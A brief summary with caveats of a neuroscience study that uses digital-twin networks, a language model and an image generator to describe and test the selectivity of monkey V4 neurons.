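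Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that neuroscientists have underestimated how interpretable single neurons are because they tested them on too few images. They used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the responses of individual cells, to screen 1.2 million photographs for each of 205 neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain. A language model described what the most activating photographs had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. These pictures raised the responses of 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, while random photographs did so for about 10%. The language model also described the least activating photographs, and pictures made from those descriptions lowered the responses of 97.6% of the neurons below the 5th percentile.

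The responses to the new pictures came from the digital twins, so any errors in those models would affect both the descriptions and the test. Pictures designed to excite or suppress a neuron are also extreme cases. Researchers would have to show that a neuron rarely responds to ordinary pictures that don't fit its description before calling it a detector.
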